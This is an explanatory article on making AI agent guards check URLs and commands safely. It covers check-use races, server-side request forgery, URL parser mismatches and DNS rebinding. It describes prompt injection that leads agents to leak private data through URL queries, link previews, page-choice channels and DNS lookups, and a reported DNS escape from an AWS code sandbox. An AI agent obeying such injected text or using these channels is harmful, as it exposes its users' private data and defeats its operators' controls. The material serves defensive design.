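# How AI agents can check URLs and commands safely just before they run

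## What happens when an AI agent opens a URL or starts a program?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to open a web page or run a command, it outputs a structured request called a tool call. Ordinary code around the model turns that request into network traffic or a running program. Many agents also have a guard, which is code that inspects each tool call and allows it, refuses it, or sends it to a person for approval.

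Agents need guards because they read web pages, emails and source files written by strangers, and what they read affects what they try to do next. A guard has to check whether a URL or command is safe just before it is used. This is hard, largely because URLs and command lines are names, and the computer looks up what they refer to when it carries out the action. A name can therefore refer to something different by then than it did during the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, or a check-use gap, and Unix programmers knew about it decades before AI agents existed.

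### From a tool call to a web request

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter in the specification of a common standard (MCP for short) by which agents call tools offered by separate server programs, gives a tool call two main parts, a name and a set of arguments. For a tool that fetches pages, the core of the request might read:

```
{ "name": "fetch_page",
  "arguments": { "url": "https://docs.example.com/guide" } }
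```

The model selects the tool, the client (the part of the agent that handles the protocol) sends the call to the server, and the server does the work and returns a result for the model to read. Inside the server, a fetch goes roughly like this:

1. An HTTP library splits the text into a scheme (`https`), a host name (`docs.example.com`), a port (443 unless the URL gives another) and a path (`/guide`).
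2. The library asks the operating system for the host's numeric addresses, and the operating system asks the Domain Name System (DNS). The answer may list several addresses, and whoever runs the domain decides what it contains.
3. The library picks one address and asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to connect to it. The network delivers packets by address alone. With `https`, the library also verifies that the other side holds a certificate for the host name.
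4. The library sends the request: the path, the host name, and any headers or credentials that the tool attaches.
5. The server answers with content or with a redirect, a response that gives another URL. Many libraries follow redirects automatically and start again at step 1, with text that neither the model nor the guard has read.

A guard that runs before step 1 can check only the text of the URL or command. Step 3 determines which machine receives the request, and step 5 can change that.

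### From a tool call to a running program

A tool that runs commands may accept either a line of text, such as `git status`, or a list of strings, such as `["git", "status"]`. The tool usually gives a line of text to a shell, a command interpreter such as bash, which rewrites the line by its own rules before running anything. If the tool receives a list, it can skip the shell and pass the strings unchanged to the operating system.

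When a command gives a program's name without a slash, as in `git`, the shell or a system library searches the directories listed in the PATH variable, in order, and takes the first executable file with that name. If another executable file called `git` is put in an earlier directory, the same command starts that file instead.

On Linux and other Unix-like systems, the tool then creates a new process, which asks the kernel to load the program file. The request includes the file's path, the argument vector (argv, the list of separate strings passed to the program) and the environment, a set of named settings such as PATH. The kernel does not interpret the arguments; the program itself interprets each string as an option, a file name or plain data. The new process also inherits its parent's working directory, user identity and usually some open files. None of this appears in the text `git status`,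 but it affects what the command does. For example, the command reports on the repository that contains the working directory and uses that repository's settings.

Opening a URL can also run a command. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes clients that open a login page by passing its URL to a shell, which may run parts of the URL as commands. Clients can prevent this by accepting only web schemes and opening the URL with a system function that doesn't use a shell.

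### Who controls the parameters

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need an account on the machine or a flaw in its software. A paragraph on a web page or a comment in a source file may be enough.

In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed (2026) argues that tool servers must treat every parameter they receive as untrusted. Servers tend to assume that parameters come from an authorised agent with vetted inputs, but a language model generates them, and anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence them. The document is one person's Internet-Draft from June 2026 and has no standing as a standard, but this argument doesn't depend on that status. Syed goes too far in writing that the MCP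 specification contains no normative security requirements. The version of 28 July 2026 requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls, though it leaves the method to the implementer.

Under the same specification, a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and clients should show the inputs before sending them. These measures help against a strange-looking request, but much less when the text looks ordinary and the problem is what it will refer to a second later.

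Injection is dangerous because the agent can do things the attacker can't. A coding agent on a laptop can usually read its user's files, and a fetch tool on a company server runs inside the company's network. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, clients should warn users that a local tool server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it.

This is a long-known problem called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its authority at the request of someone who lacks it. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) illustrates it with a printing program that can read every file on a machine because it has to write to a protected print queue. The program should print only files that the person asking could read, but it has no easy way to tell who is entitled to have a given file opened. An agent is in much the same position, with the added problem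 that the request may not come from the person it appears to come from.

### Server-side request forgery

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is the URL version of the confused deputy problem. An attacker makes a trusted machine send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. According to MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, the forged request starts inside a server that typically has broader access than an outside client, and the attacker exploits that access.

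The nearest targets are loopback services, which accept connections only from their own machine, at addresses such as 127.0.0.1. OWASP (2024), a foundation for web software security, notes that many servers run such services without authentication. These services are left open on the assumption that only local software can connect, but a fetch tool is local software. The next nearest targets are on private networks, which use address ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8 and 192.168.0.0/16 that the public internet does not route. A request that starts behind the company's firewall can reach them without crossing it. agwa.name's *Preventing Server Side Request Forgery in Golang* (2019) explains that the request appears to come from a trusted source, so the internal service may perform a privileged action or return data that the fetching program then relays to the attacker.

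The third target, the metadata service, exists only in cloud computing and is the most valuable. Cloud providers run this service to give each machine information about itself, its network and its storage. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts its version at the address 169.254.169.254, which only software on the machine can reach. The service also provides temporary credentials for any role that the customer has given the machine. This means customers no longer have to write long-lived secrets into their programs, but one forged request can return working credentials for a cloud account.

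The breach of the American bank Capital One is the standard example of server-side request forgery. According to *Server Side Request Forgery*, the attacker obtained credentials with a forged request, then used them to reach and control further resources. The failings it lists include a misconfigured web application firewall (a filter in front of a web server) and a server that forwarded a request it should have rejected.

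AWS has since made the service harder to misuse. In version 2, a program must first send a PUT request, rather than the GET request used to fetch a page, and then include the token it receives in every later request, according to AWS's *Use the Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata*. A tool that can only send plain GET requests cannot complete these steps, but one that lets its caller choose the method and headers can. Blocking the service's well-known address is not enough either, because the service also has an IPv6 address, fd00:ec2::254, according to AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance*.

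An attacker can benefit from SSRF without reading the response. Model Context Protocol guidance points out that error messages can reveal the layout of an internal network, and that a POST request (the kind that submits data) can change something on an internal service. It also warns that when a client logs in to a tool server, it fetches several URLs that the server supplies, and a malicious server can supply internal addresses. The client fetches these URLs without involving the model, so a guard that inspects only the model's tool calls would miss them.

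These weaknesses all predate agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) separates traditional threats that AI amplifies from new ones, and SSRF belongs in the first group. *Otto Support*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, calls SSRF an old web vulnerability "in new packaging" and examines recent cases, including one involving Microsoft's document converter MarkItDown.

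### The gap between check and use

The obvious defence is to check where a URL leads before opening it, and refuse if the destination is forbidden. Unix programmers tried the same approach with files, and their failure is the best-studied example of the fault.

Some Unix programs run with the privileges of the program's owner, often the all-powerful root user, whoever starts them. Such a setuid program needs to know whether the person who started it may read a given file. In 1979 Unix gained a system call for that question, `access()`, and the natural way to use it looks like this:

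```
if (access(path, R_OK) == 0) {      /* may this user read it? */
    fd = open(path, O_RDONLY);      /* then open it           */
}
```

The `access()` call tests the rights of the user who started the program, but the `open()` call uses the rights of the program itself, which can open any file. Each call looks up `path` separately. If the user replaces the file with a link to a protected file between the two calls, the program checks the original file but opens the protected one.

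In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) call this fault a binding flaw, because the program wrongly assumes that a name stays bound to the same object. They say the flaw is exploitable only under two conditions. The program must leave an interval between two operations, the second of which relies on the first, and an attacker must be able to make that assumption false during the interval. A file in a directory that no attacker can alter is therefore safe from this flaw, even if the program leaves such an interval.

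If object(name, t) is the thing that a name refers to at time t, the guard tests object(name, t1) and the action uses object(name, t2). The test protects only if these are the same object and the property that the guard tested still holds at t2. The second condition is necessary because, as Bishop and Dilger note, an attacker can alter the object itself without changing what the name refers to, for instance by rewriting an approved script.

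An agent's tool calls are full of such names:

| Name in the tool call | What the action reaches | Who can change the link |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | An IP address | Whoever controls the domain's DNS records |
| URL | The last page in a chain of redirects | Every server in the chain |
| File path | A file | Anyone who can alter a directory on the path |
| Command name | A program file | Anyone who can set PATH or write to one of its directories |

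For the file path, Bishop and Dilger prove something stronger than the table shows. Let w(x) be true if some untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval. Then for a path through directories d1 to dn to a file f,

w(d1/d2/…/dn/f) = w(d1) or w(d2) or … or w(dn) or w(f).

One poorly protected directory makes the whole path untrustworthy, even if the file at the end is well protected. Whether `/tmp/X` and `../tmp/X` refer to the same file also depends on the working directory of the process. So a guard and a tool that run in different directories can resolve the same relative path to different files, even without an attacker.

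Agents add a longer gap between checking something and using it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) finds this gap between a tool call that reads a file or a calendar and a later call that relies on what the first returned.

### Why a shorter gap is still a gap

In a true race, where the attacker has to make a change between the check and the action, moving the check closer to the action makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) measured how often attacks on the `access()` and `open()` pair succeeded on four machines. They succeeded once in 1.5 million attempts on a Linux machine with one processor, 14 times in a million on a similar machine running FreeBSD, and 1,316 times in a million on an early-1990s workstation. On a machine with two processors, they succeeded 117,573 times in a million, or nearly 12%,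 because the attacker's program could run at the same time as the victim's.

The attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts, which took about 13 hours, so it succeeded roughly once an hour. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the attacker chooses n. Agents can allow many attempts, since the Model Context Protocol specification recommends returning tool errors to the model so that it can adjust its parameters and retry.

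Repeating the check doesn't close the gap either. Dean and Hu prove this under three assumptions: the program can check permission only through the path name, no checking call also returns a fixed handle on the file it checked, and the attacker can win every race. The attacker swaps in the good file just before each check and the bad file just after it. Every check then tests the good file and every other call acts on the bad one, so even a program that compares all its results finds no inconsistency. They add that the same reasoning applies whenever a program cannot check something and acquire it in one step.

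After proving that, they tried dropping the third assumption. Because real attackers lose most races, their program repeats the check and the opening k more times, confirming each time that it has opened the same file. The attacker must now win 2k + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning one race is p, the chance of winning them all is about p^(2k+1), which they estimated at below 10^−15 for k = 7.

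A year later, Borisov and colleagues defeated the scheme at that setting in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 of 100 on Linux and all 100 on Solaris. The arithmetic was correct, but the value of p was wrong because it came from a weaker attacker. Dean and Hu had matched their attacker's delays to the victim's as well as they could, but the new attack also slowed the victim's file lookups and detected when each of its system calls began. In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues (2008) observed that slowing the lookups in this way wins many such races deterministically. A success rate measured with one attack is therefore a poor basis for a guarantee against others.

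A check on a host name can fail even without a race. In DNS rebinding, an attacker who runs a domain's name server can give one address to the guard and another to the HTTP library. The attack needs a second lookup, but it can work however soon that lookup follows the first.

### Four remedies

What does work follows from the proof's other assumptions, or from making the race matter less.

Pinning means looking the name up once and using the result for both the check and the action. The result is a file descriptor (the handle that `open()` returns) for a file, and an IP address for a URL. Bishop and Dilger compare a path name to an indirect pointer, which someone can redirect partway along, and a descriptor to a direct one. Once a call has turned the name into a descriptor, no other process can change which file that descriptor refers to. But a pinned object may lack information that the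 check needs. Dean and Hu observe that `fstat()`, which reports on an open file, returns the file's own permissions but not those of the directories leading to it. A file's contents can also still change after it is pinned.

A program can also combine the check and the use into one operation, leaving no gap between them. Dean and Hu suggest a new option for `open()` that would make the kernel apply the rights of the user who started the program while it opens the file. Without a kernel change, a program can start a helper process that permanently gives up its extra privileges, opens the file as the ordinary user and passes the file descriptor back. The only permission check is then the one the kernel makes as it opens the file. On the network, an egress proxy can combine the check and the connection. All outgoing connections must pass through this separate service, which looks up the name,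 checks the address and connects to that same address itself.

The third option is for the program to acquire the object first, inspect the object it acquired, and only then use it. For example, an HTTP library can open a connection, read the address at the other end, and close the connection before sending the request. Syed's draft similarly requires servers to validate the address at connection time rather than when they parse the URL. This works only if acquiring the object is harmless. Dean and Hu mention tape drives that rewind when a program opens them, and an attacker can learn from a bare connection to an internal port that something is listening there.

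The last remedy limits what the action can do instead of changing how the name is handled. Syed recommends that the operating system or the container (an isolated environment for running programs) restrict a server's outgoing connections, independently of any validation in the application. Model Context Protocol guidance likewise says that clients should start local tool servers with few initial privileges and in a sandbox, where something outside the process enforces limits on files, network and system calls. If a fetch tool has no route to the metadata service, it cannot fetch credentials from it, even if the guard approved the URL or the attacker won the race. But such limits are coarse, because an agent that reads the public web needs a connection that can also reach the attacker's own server.

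## What can be decided about a URL before its name is looked up?

A guard can read a URL's protocol and host from its text alone, and can check that text for anything suspicious. It should do this before looking up the host's name, because the lookup sends information to whoever runs the name's server.

### A rule for each part

A URL with every part filled in looks like this:

```
https://ana:pw@docs.example.com:8443/guide/start?lang=en#top

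scheme             https
user information   ana:pw
host               docs.example.com
port               8443
path               /guide/start
query              lang=en
fragment           top
```

The client keeps the fragment to itself and sends the path and query to the server. A guard for an agent that reads web pages can apply these rules:

| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Require one, and permit only `http` and `https` | `file` reads local files, and other schemes can start other programs |
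| User information | Refuse it | It can disguise the host, and it puts passwords into logs |
| Host | Normalise it, then match it against a policy | Different spellings can name the same host |
| Port | Permit 80 and 443 unless the operator adds others | Other ports often belong to databases and administration tools |
| Path and query | Refuse control characters and limit the length | The remote server interprets them, and they can carry data |

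User information in a URL can mislead people because they read from left to right and see it before the host. In `https://docs.example.com@other.test/`, `docs.example.com` is a user name, and the request goes to `other.test`. Few pages that an agent needs to read require user information, so refusing URLs that contain it will rarely block a needed page.

DNS ignores case, and software converts names with non-ASCII characters to an ASCII form before looking them up. For example, `bücher.example` becomes `xn--bcher-kva.example`. Before comparing host names, a guard should normalise them by making the same conversion, changing capitals to lowercase and removing any final dot.

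Converting names to ASCII also lets an exact comparison distinguish domains that look alike. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for a tool that Claude models use to read web pages, warns that a Cyrillic letter can make a different domain look identical to a familiar one. The two names have different ASCII forms. A person who copies the wrong one into the list of permitted hosts may not notice, so the documentation recommends using ASCII names in such lists and auditing them regularly.

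### Matching a host name

An allowlist is a list of what is permitted, with everything else refused or sent to a person. Suppose the list contains `library.test`, and the operator wants to permit its subdomains too. Three ways of matching give different results:

| Host in the URL | Contains `library.test` | Ends with `library.test` | Equals it, or ends with `.library.test` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs.library.test` | Accept | Accept | Accept |
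| `library.test.other.example` | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| `mylibrary.test` | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

Control over a domain name runs from right to left. Whoever owns `other.example` can create any name beneath it, including one that begins with `library.test`, which a substring match would accept. A plain suffix match also fails, because a stranger can register `mylibrary.test`. The dot in the third test makes the match start at a label boundary, between two parts of the name. Searching the whole URL for a permitted name is worse than any of these, because the name could appear in the query of a URL for a different host.

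Even the correct test accepts every subdomain. That may be reasonable for a company's own domain, but it's a mistake for a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain. There, the guard should match the full host exactly. The domain filter in Anthropic's tool includes subdomains automatically, so an operator who allows a shared hosting domain also allows every customer's subdomain.

The same filter accepts entries with a path, such as `example.com/blog`. A path rule is weaker than a host rule because the remote server determines how to interpret the path. *Be Aware of What You Let Pass* (2025) examined 53 real vulnerabilities in Java web applications in which the login check and the request router handled paths differently. For example, one might remove a `/./` from the path while the other leaves it in. Those mismatches arose inside a single application, and a guard that compares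 paths for someone else's server has even less information about how that server will route them.

### When two parsers read one URL differently

All these rules depend on the guard and the HTTP library parsing the same host from the URL. If they parse different hosts, the guard approves one destination and the library contacts another, a fault known as a parser mismatch. *Don’t mix URL parsers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2022), a blog post by Daniel Stenberg, who develops the download tool curl, describes how easily this happens when a program checks a URL with one parser, then passes the original string to a library that uses another.

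The disagreement starts with the standards. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) notes that two standards define URLs: RFC 3986, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the URL Living Standard, from WHATWG, the group in which browser makers write web standards. Many parsers try to follow both, or still follow obsolete RFCs. RFC 3986 gives a grammar for valid URLs and mostly leaves the handling of invalid ones up to the software. The WHATWG standard describes an algorithm that also repairs many malformed URLs, because browsers have to handle whatever people type.

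| Text in the URL | Under RFC 3986 | Under the WHATWG standard |
|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.com\guide` | Invalid; a lenient parser may take `docs.example.com\guide` as the host | The backslash counts as a slash, so the host is `docs.example.com` |
| `http://3221225985/` | A host name that consists of digits | The IPv4 address 192.0.2.1 |
| A tab inside the host | Invalid | The parser removes the tab |
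| Two `@` signs before the path | Invalid; some parsers split at the first | The parser splits at the last |

An anonymous web tool called urldiffer runs a URL through two parsers, shows the results side by side and flags any difference in the host. One is a WHATWG parser, and the other is a looser one modelled on RFC 3986 that splits URLs the way many validators do. A difference matters when the check that permits a request uses one parser and the code that sends it uses the other.

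The second row of the table works because an IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, which people usually write as four bytes. For 192.0.2.1, an address reserved for documentation, the number is

192 × 2^24 + 0 × 2^16 + 2 × 2^8 + 1 = 3,221,225,985.

A WHATWG parser also accepts `0xC0000201`, `0300.0.2.1` and `192.0.513` as spellings of `192.0.2.1`. RFC 3986 recognises only four decimal numbers without leading zeros as an IPv4 address, so under its rules the other spellings are ordinary names. A guard that searches the text for forbidden addresses will miss these spellings. A strict URL parser isn't enough by itself either, because the lookup functions of many operating systems accept them too. The simplest policy is to refuse all numeric hosts. If an agent needs them, the guard should convert each one to its standard form and then classify it as it would any address that DNS returned.

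Security researchers have known about the problem since at least 2017, when Orange Tsai gave a talk on exploiting URL parsers, *A New Era Of SSRF*, which Stenberg's post cites. The security firms Claroty and Snyk later built on Tsai's work. They compared 16 libraries and tools, including curl, Chrome and the standard parsers of Python, Java and Go, and Claroty sorts the unexpected behaviour into five kinds. In one case, a check meant to allow only the local machine used one parser, but the code behind it read the URL differently and fetched a program class from a remote location. Snyk attributes most of the vulnerabilities to the use of several parsers at once or to parsers that followed different RFCs.

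Mature libraries have these faults too. Kallus and Smith (2023) generated URLs automatically, gave each one to several Python parsers and compared the outputs, a method called differential fuzzing. Earlier differential fuzzers had compared only whether each program succeeded or failed, so they missed cases where two parsers both accept a URL but extract different hosts. Kallus and Smith found bugs in Python's standard URL parser and in the most downloaded package on PyPI, Python's public package index.

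Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar mismatches in web servers and proxies. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) describes attacks in which two programs handling the same request interpret its path differently, for example because only one of them decodes an encoded question mark. If one of the programs is a cache, an attacker may be able to collect another person's account information from it. *CornerCase* (2026) used a language model to generate tests from protocol specifications and found that a correctly encoded null byte could send the web server h2o into a redirect loop, which its developers have since fixed. RFC 3986 allows encoded null bytes but advises applications to reject them unless they expect raw data, so checking that a URL is syntactically valid isn't enough for a guard.

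### Parse once and discard the string

The repair is to give the text one reading and use that reading for everything afterwards. The security firm Sonar recommends putting URLs into a standard form before any security check and using a single parsing library throughout. In outline:

```
refuse if text contains a backslash, whitespace or control character
u = parse(text)
refuse unless u.scheme is "http" or "https"
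refuse if u has user information
refuse unless u.port is permitted
refuse unless host_permitted(u.host)
request = build(u.scheme, u.host, u.port, u.path, u.query)
```

The first line comes before the parser because a tolerant parser could silently repair the text, leaving nothing for later checks to find. The guard should also fail closed, so if the parser reports an error, the guard refuses the URL instead of passing it to the HTTP library. After the last line, no code should use `text` again, even to retry a failed request.

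For HTTP libraries that accept only a string, the guard can build a new URL from the checked parts and pass that to the library. This is weaker than sharing the parsed object because the library will parse the URL again, but the new string contains none of the characters that the guard refused. The guard can add some protection by parsing the new string and checking that the parts haven't changed.

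The guard should leave a path's encoding unchanged, because decoding `%2F` to a slash and sending the result may request a different page from the one in the original URL. Attackers also encode characters twice, so that one round of decoding doesn't reveal them. The guard should refuse unsafe paths, including those with encoded null bytes, rather than rewrite them.

The best recent evidence for normalising first concerns request bodies. *WAFFLED* (2025) studied how web application firewalls and the applications behind them parse the same request differently. It concludes that its HTTP-Normalizer could in theory prevent every bypass found in the study without much effect on usability. It adds that compatibility and customers' requirements can keep firewall vendors from following the standards strictly. An agent's fetch tool can be stricter, because it can refuse an odd URL and let the model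 look for another page.

### How a harmless-looking URL can carry data out

A correctly parsed URL for a public website can still leak private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the URLs visitors request. An injected instruction can lead the model to put an email address or a document title into a query, as in `https://other.example/collect?data=...`, and the site's owner can then read it in the log. The request may run in the background, when software loads an image or previews a link, and the model's answer to the user may not mention it.

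Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured this in a local test system. They hid instructions in the titles, descriptions and snippets that software uses to build link previews, then recorded whether the agent sent out private information. Over 480 runs, it did so with a probability of about 0.89. The agent used a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, so the figure shows how badly an unprotected agent can do and isn't an estimate for the strongest models. OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most such attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But the same post includes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that worked half the time in testing. The guard therefore shouldn't depend on the model refusing, although refusals help.

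Asking the user isn't a reliable substitute. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies models with hidden backdoors, notes that people usually approve a whole tool, such as web search, without seeing the URLs it will request. Interfaces often cut long URLs short, and any private data in them may be encoded so that users wouldn't recognize it. Software that looks for encoded data raises many false alarms, because ordinary websites encode their parameters too.

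A strict host allowlist stops data from going directly to an unknown server, but according to the same paper, it would severely limit agents that are useful because they can read widely. OpenAI adds that a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere, and that frequent warnings teach people to click through them. An allowlist also fails if the attacker can read the data on a permitted site, for example in the statistics of their own account there. An allowlist works best for an agent with a narrow job and a few known sources.

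### OpenAI's rule: fetch URLs that are already public

OpenAI's January 2026 post describes a test that checks the exact URL rather than only its host. The company runs a crawler that finds public pages much as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has already recorded that URL. If it has, the agent may load the page. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

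This works because the crawler's record doesn't depend on the conversation. If a model has just written a user's address into a query, the resulting URL is unlikely to be in that record. The guard doesn't need to recognise the address or decode anything. In its March post, OpenAI calls the system Safe Url and says it can show the user the information that would be sent. This is more useful than showing a long URL and expecting the user to find the private part.

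The rule still lets the agent choose among public URLs, and that choice can carry information. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on the security blog Embrace The Red. If an attacker has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, the order in which an agent visits them can spell out a secret. A choice among N URLs carries at most log2 N bits, which is about 5.2 bits for 36 pages and 12 bits for 4,096. A secret of 16 letters and digits would take 16 visits, or eight if the attacker had a page for every pair of characters.

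The blog suggests caching responses for a few minutes, or preventing an agent from visiting the same URL twice in a session. Either would narrow the channel without closing it. With 36 pages and no repeat visits, the choice and order of pages could still carry about 140 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. If requests arrived in an unpredictable order, the attacker would learn only which pages the agent had visited, which is at most 36 bits. A site with more pages would raise both limits.

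It also matters whether every part of a product uses the rule. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI added its first URL check to ChatGPT in December 2023 but left it out of some places, including the macOS and iOS apps. The blog's author later found ways around the check, which he says OpenAI addressed around August 2025. OpenAI claims only to protect against quiet leaks through the URL and doesn't promise that the page's content is trustworthy or free of malicious instructions.

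The rule causes the most trouble when a harmless URL is new or private. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search link that contains the user's city. The link may be what the user wants, but it also reveals to the search service where the user lives. If a website asks OpenAI not to catalogue it, the system asks the user to confirm every link to that site. OpenAI objects to allowlists because frequent warnings train people to click through them, but the same objection applies to its own warnings whenever a task involves many unlisted pages. To apply the rule, a small developer would also need access to a large web index built without any user data.

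### Anthropic's rule: fetch URLs already in the conversation

Anthropic's rule depends on where the agent got the URL. An English edition of its documentation from the time of Claude 4.6 states that Claude is "not allowed to dynamically construct URLs." A newer Chinese edition, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, sets out the permitted sources in more detail:

- A URL may come from a user message, a result of a client tool (one that the developer's own software runs), or an earlier web search or fetch.
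- A URL doesn't qualify if it appears only in Claude's own output or only in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.
- Results from Anthropic's code execution tool and its MCP connector don't qualify either.

These restrictions stop the simplest leak, in which the model adds private data to an attacker's address, unless the finished URL gets into a permitted source. The tool also refuses private addresses, schemes other than HTTP and HTTPS, URLs longer than 250 characters, and URLs that seem to contain a password or API key. It allows a credential that appears in the system prompt or the text of a user message. A credential filter like this can catch an exposed key but would let a private document title through.

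The weak point is that "in the conversation" covers text from many authors. When Anthropic released the tool, the developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that user messages and tool results can contain untrusted text. For example, an application may paste an incoming email into a user message, and any URL in the email then qualifies. Willison considered the tool's domain allowlist a stronger protection.

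Anthropic's newer documentation describes a second route, through client tools. If Claude writes a program that prints a URL and a client tool runs it, the URL comes back in a tool result and qualifies by default, even though Claude wrote it. An error message that quotes Claude's text has the same effect. Developers can close this route with the `url_sources` setting, which can exclude all client tools or permit only those on a list. The setting can also exclude named tools and permit the rest, but then URLs from any tool the developer adds later qualify automatically. Listing the permitted tools is safer because new tools stay excluded until the developer adds them to the list.

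The choice channel in OpenAI's rule exists here too, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for a crawler. Once the agent fetches the attacker's page, it may fetch any link on it, and each of those pages can supply new links. A ban on repeat visits therefore wouldn't limit the total leak, but a cap on fetches would, since m fetches, each from a choice of N links, carry at most m × log2 N bits. Ten fetches with 1,000 links each could carry about 100 bits. Anthropic's tool has a `max_uses` setting that caps fetches, but there is no default limit, and the count covers only a single turn of the conversation. The older documentation describes a "residual risk" and suggests turning the tool off, limiting its uses or restricting its domains if leaks are a concern.

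The rule needs no web index, so other developers could copy it with a list of URLs and a record of where each one came from. However, it also stops the agent from composing harmless URLs. The agent can't change a page number, fill in a search form's address or follow a documented URL pattern unless the finished URL comes from a permitted source. Developers also have to repeat any URL from the system prompt in a user message.

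A rule inside the fetch tool doesn't cover other software that opens links. The security firm PromptArmor reports that if an agent posts a link containing private data in a messaging app such as Slack or Telegram, the app may fetch the link to build a preview before anyone clicks. It says the agent OpenClaw is exposed in this way by default on Telegram. The guard should therefore apply the same rules to links in outgoing messages, or the operator should turn previews off.

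### A lookup can also carry data

Looking up a hostname can leak data even if the agent never connects to the host. To find the address of `report7.other.example`, a program usually asks a resolver, a server that looks up names on behalf of others. If the resolver has no stored answer, it asks other servers, and the full name normally reaches the name server for `other.example`. Whoever runs that server learns that someone asked about `report7`. If the name contained a private word instead of `report7`, the lookup would reveal that word, and blocking the web request afterwards wouldn't undo the leak.

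The security firm BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports this weakness in an AWS service for running agents' code. AWS had advertised the service's sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access." Code in the sandbox couldn't open an ordinary connection to the researchers' server but could still send public DNS queries. The researchers used queries and replies as a two-way channel to run commands and retrieve test files from AWS storage that the sandbox had permission to read. An attacker would first have to get code running in the sandbox, but BeyondTrust argues that prompt injection or a compromised software package could make that possible.

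BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it the same month and decided in December to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that the service was operating as expected and that sandbox mode allowed DNS so that programs could reach Amazon's S3 storage. For complete isolation, it recommended VPC mode, which runs the service inside a private network that the customer configures. The Hacker News reported this position in March 2026, but AWS then closed the channel in sandbox mode on 15 April, according to a later update from BeyondTrust.

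VPC mode isn't automatically safe either. A developer who writes the personal blog haitmg.pl tried the same method in each of the service's network modes. He found sandbox mode much tighter, but in VPC mode data could still leave through DNS unless the customer had added a DNS firewall, which restricts the names that programs can look up. This is one person's test, but it is consistent with AWS's description of VPC mode, which the customer has to configure.

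A guard should therefore parse the URL, check each part, match the host, and apply any rule about where the URL came from before it sends a DNS query. Many designers are tempted to send the query first, to find out whether the name leads to a private address. The URL rule in Syed's draft, for example, doesn't limit which names a server may look up, so a server that followed only that rule could send a forbidden URL's host name to the attacker before refusing the URL.

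## How can an agent connect only to the address it has checked?

A URL can pass every text check and still lead to a private address, so the guard has to look up the hostname and check the resulting address. Many guards do this and then hand the URL to an HTTP library, which looks up the hostname again. In DNS rebinding, an attacker returns different addresses for the two lookups.

### Two lookups, two answers

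Suppose an attacker owns `other.example` and runs its name server. In the timeline below, 203.0.113.10 is a documentation address that stands in for the attacker's public web server, and 10.0.0.5 is a machine on the agent's private network.

| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The guard looks up `a1.other.example` | The attacker's name server answers 203.0.113.10 |
| 20 ms | The guard checks that address | It looks public, so the guard approves the URL |
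| 21 ms | The HTTP library looks up the same name | The attacker's name server answers 10.0.0.5 |
| 40 ms | The library connects to 10.0.0.5 | The internal machine receives the request |

Each DNS answer has a time to live (TTL), which limits how long caches may keep the answer. The attacker sets the TTL to zero, so the second lookup goes back to the attacker's server.

The guard can't prevent this attack by being faster. In the file attacks described earlier, the attacker had to swap a file at the right moment. Here, the attacker's name server answers each query, so it can return a different address for the second lookup whether the two lookups are an hour or a microsecond apart.

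The attacker's name server only has to distinguish the first query from the second, which is easy if each attempt uses a new name. *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* (Jackson, Barth and colleagues, 2009) describes a test system that put a one-time number in every name. Its name server returned a harmless address for the first query containing a given number and the target's address for later ones.

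The attack can work even if the server doesn't count. Suppose it gives the private address at random, with probability q, and the guard makes k separate lookups before the library makes its own. The attack succeeds if all k answers are public and the last one is private, which has probability

(1 − q)^k × q.

The attacker's best choice is q = 1/(k + 1), which gives a 1 in 4 chance of success against one check and about 4.3% against eight. At 4.3%, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is almost 99%. Dean and Hu's repeated file checks were supposed to reduce the attacker's chances exponentially, but here the chance falls only roughly in inverse proportion to the number of checks. A server that counts the checks correctly can succeed every time.

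A cache between the agent and the attacker's server can stop the attack by keeping the first answer despite its zero TTL. The guard can't rely on this, because it usually doesn't control the cache and can't tell how long the cache keeps an answer. DNSSEC, which signs DNS answers, doesn't stop the attack. Jackson and colleagues point out that the attacker owns the domain and can legitimately sign both answers.

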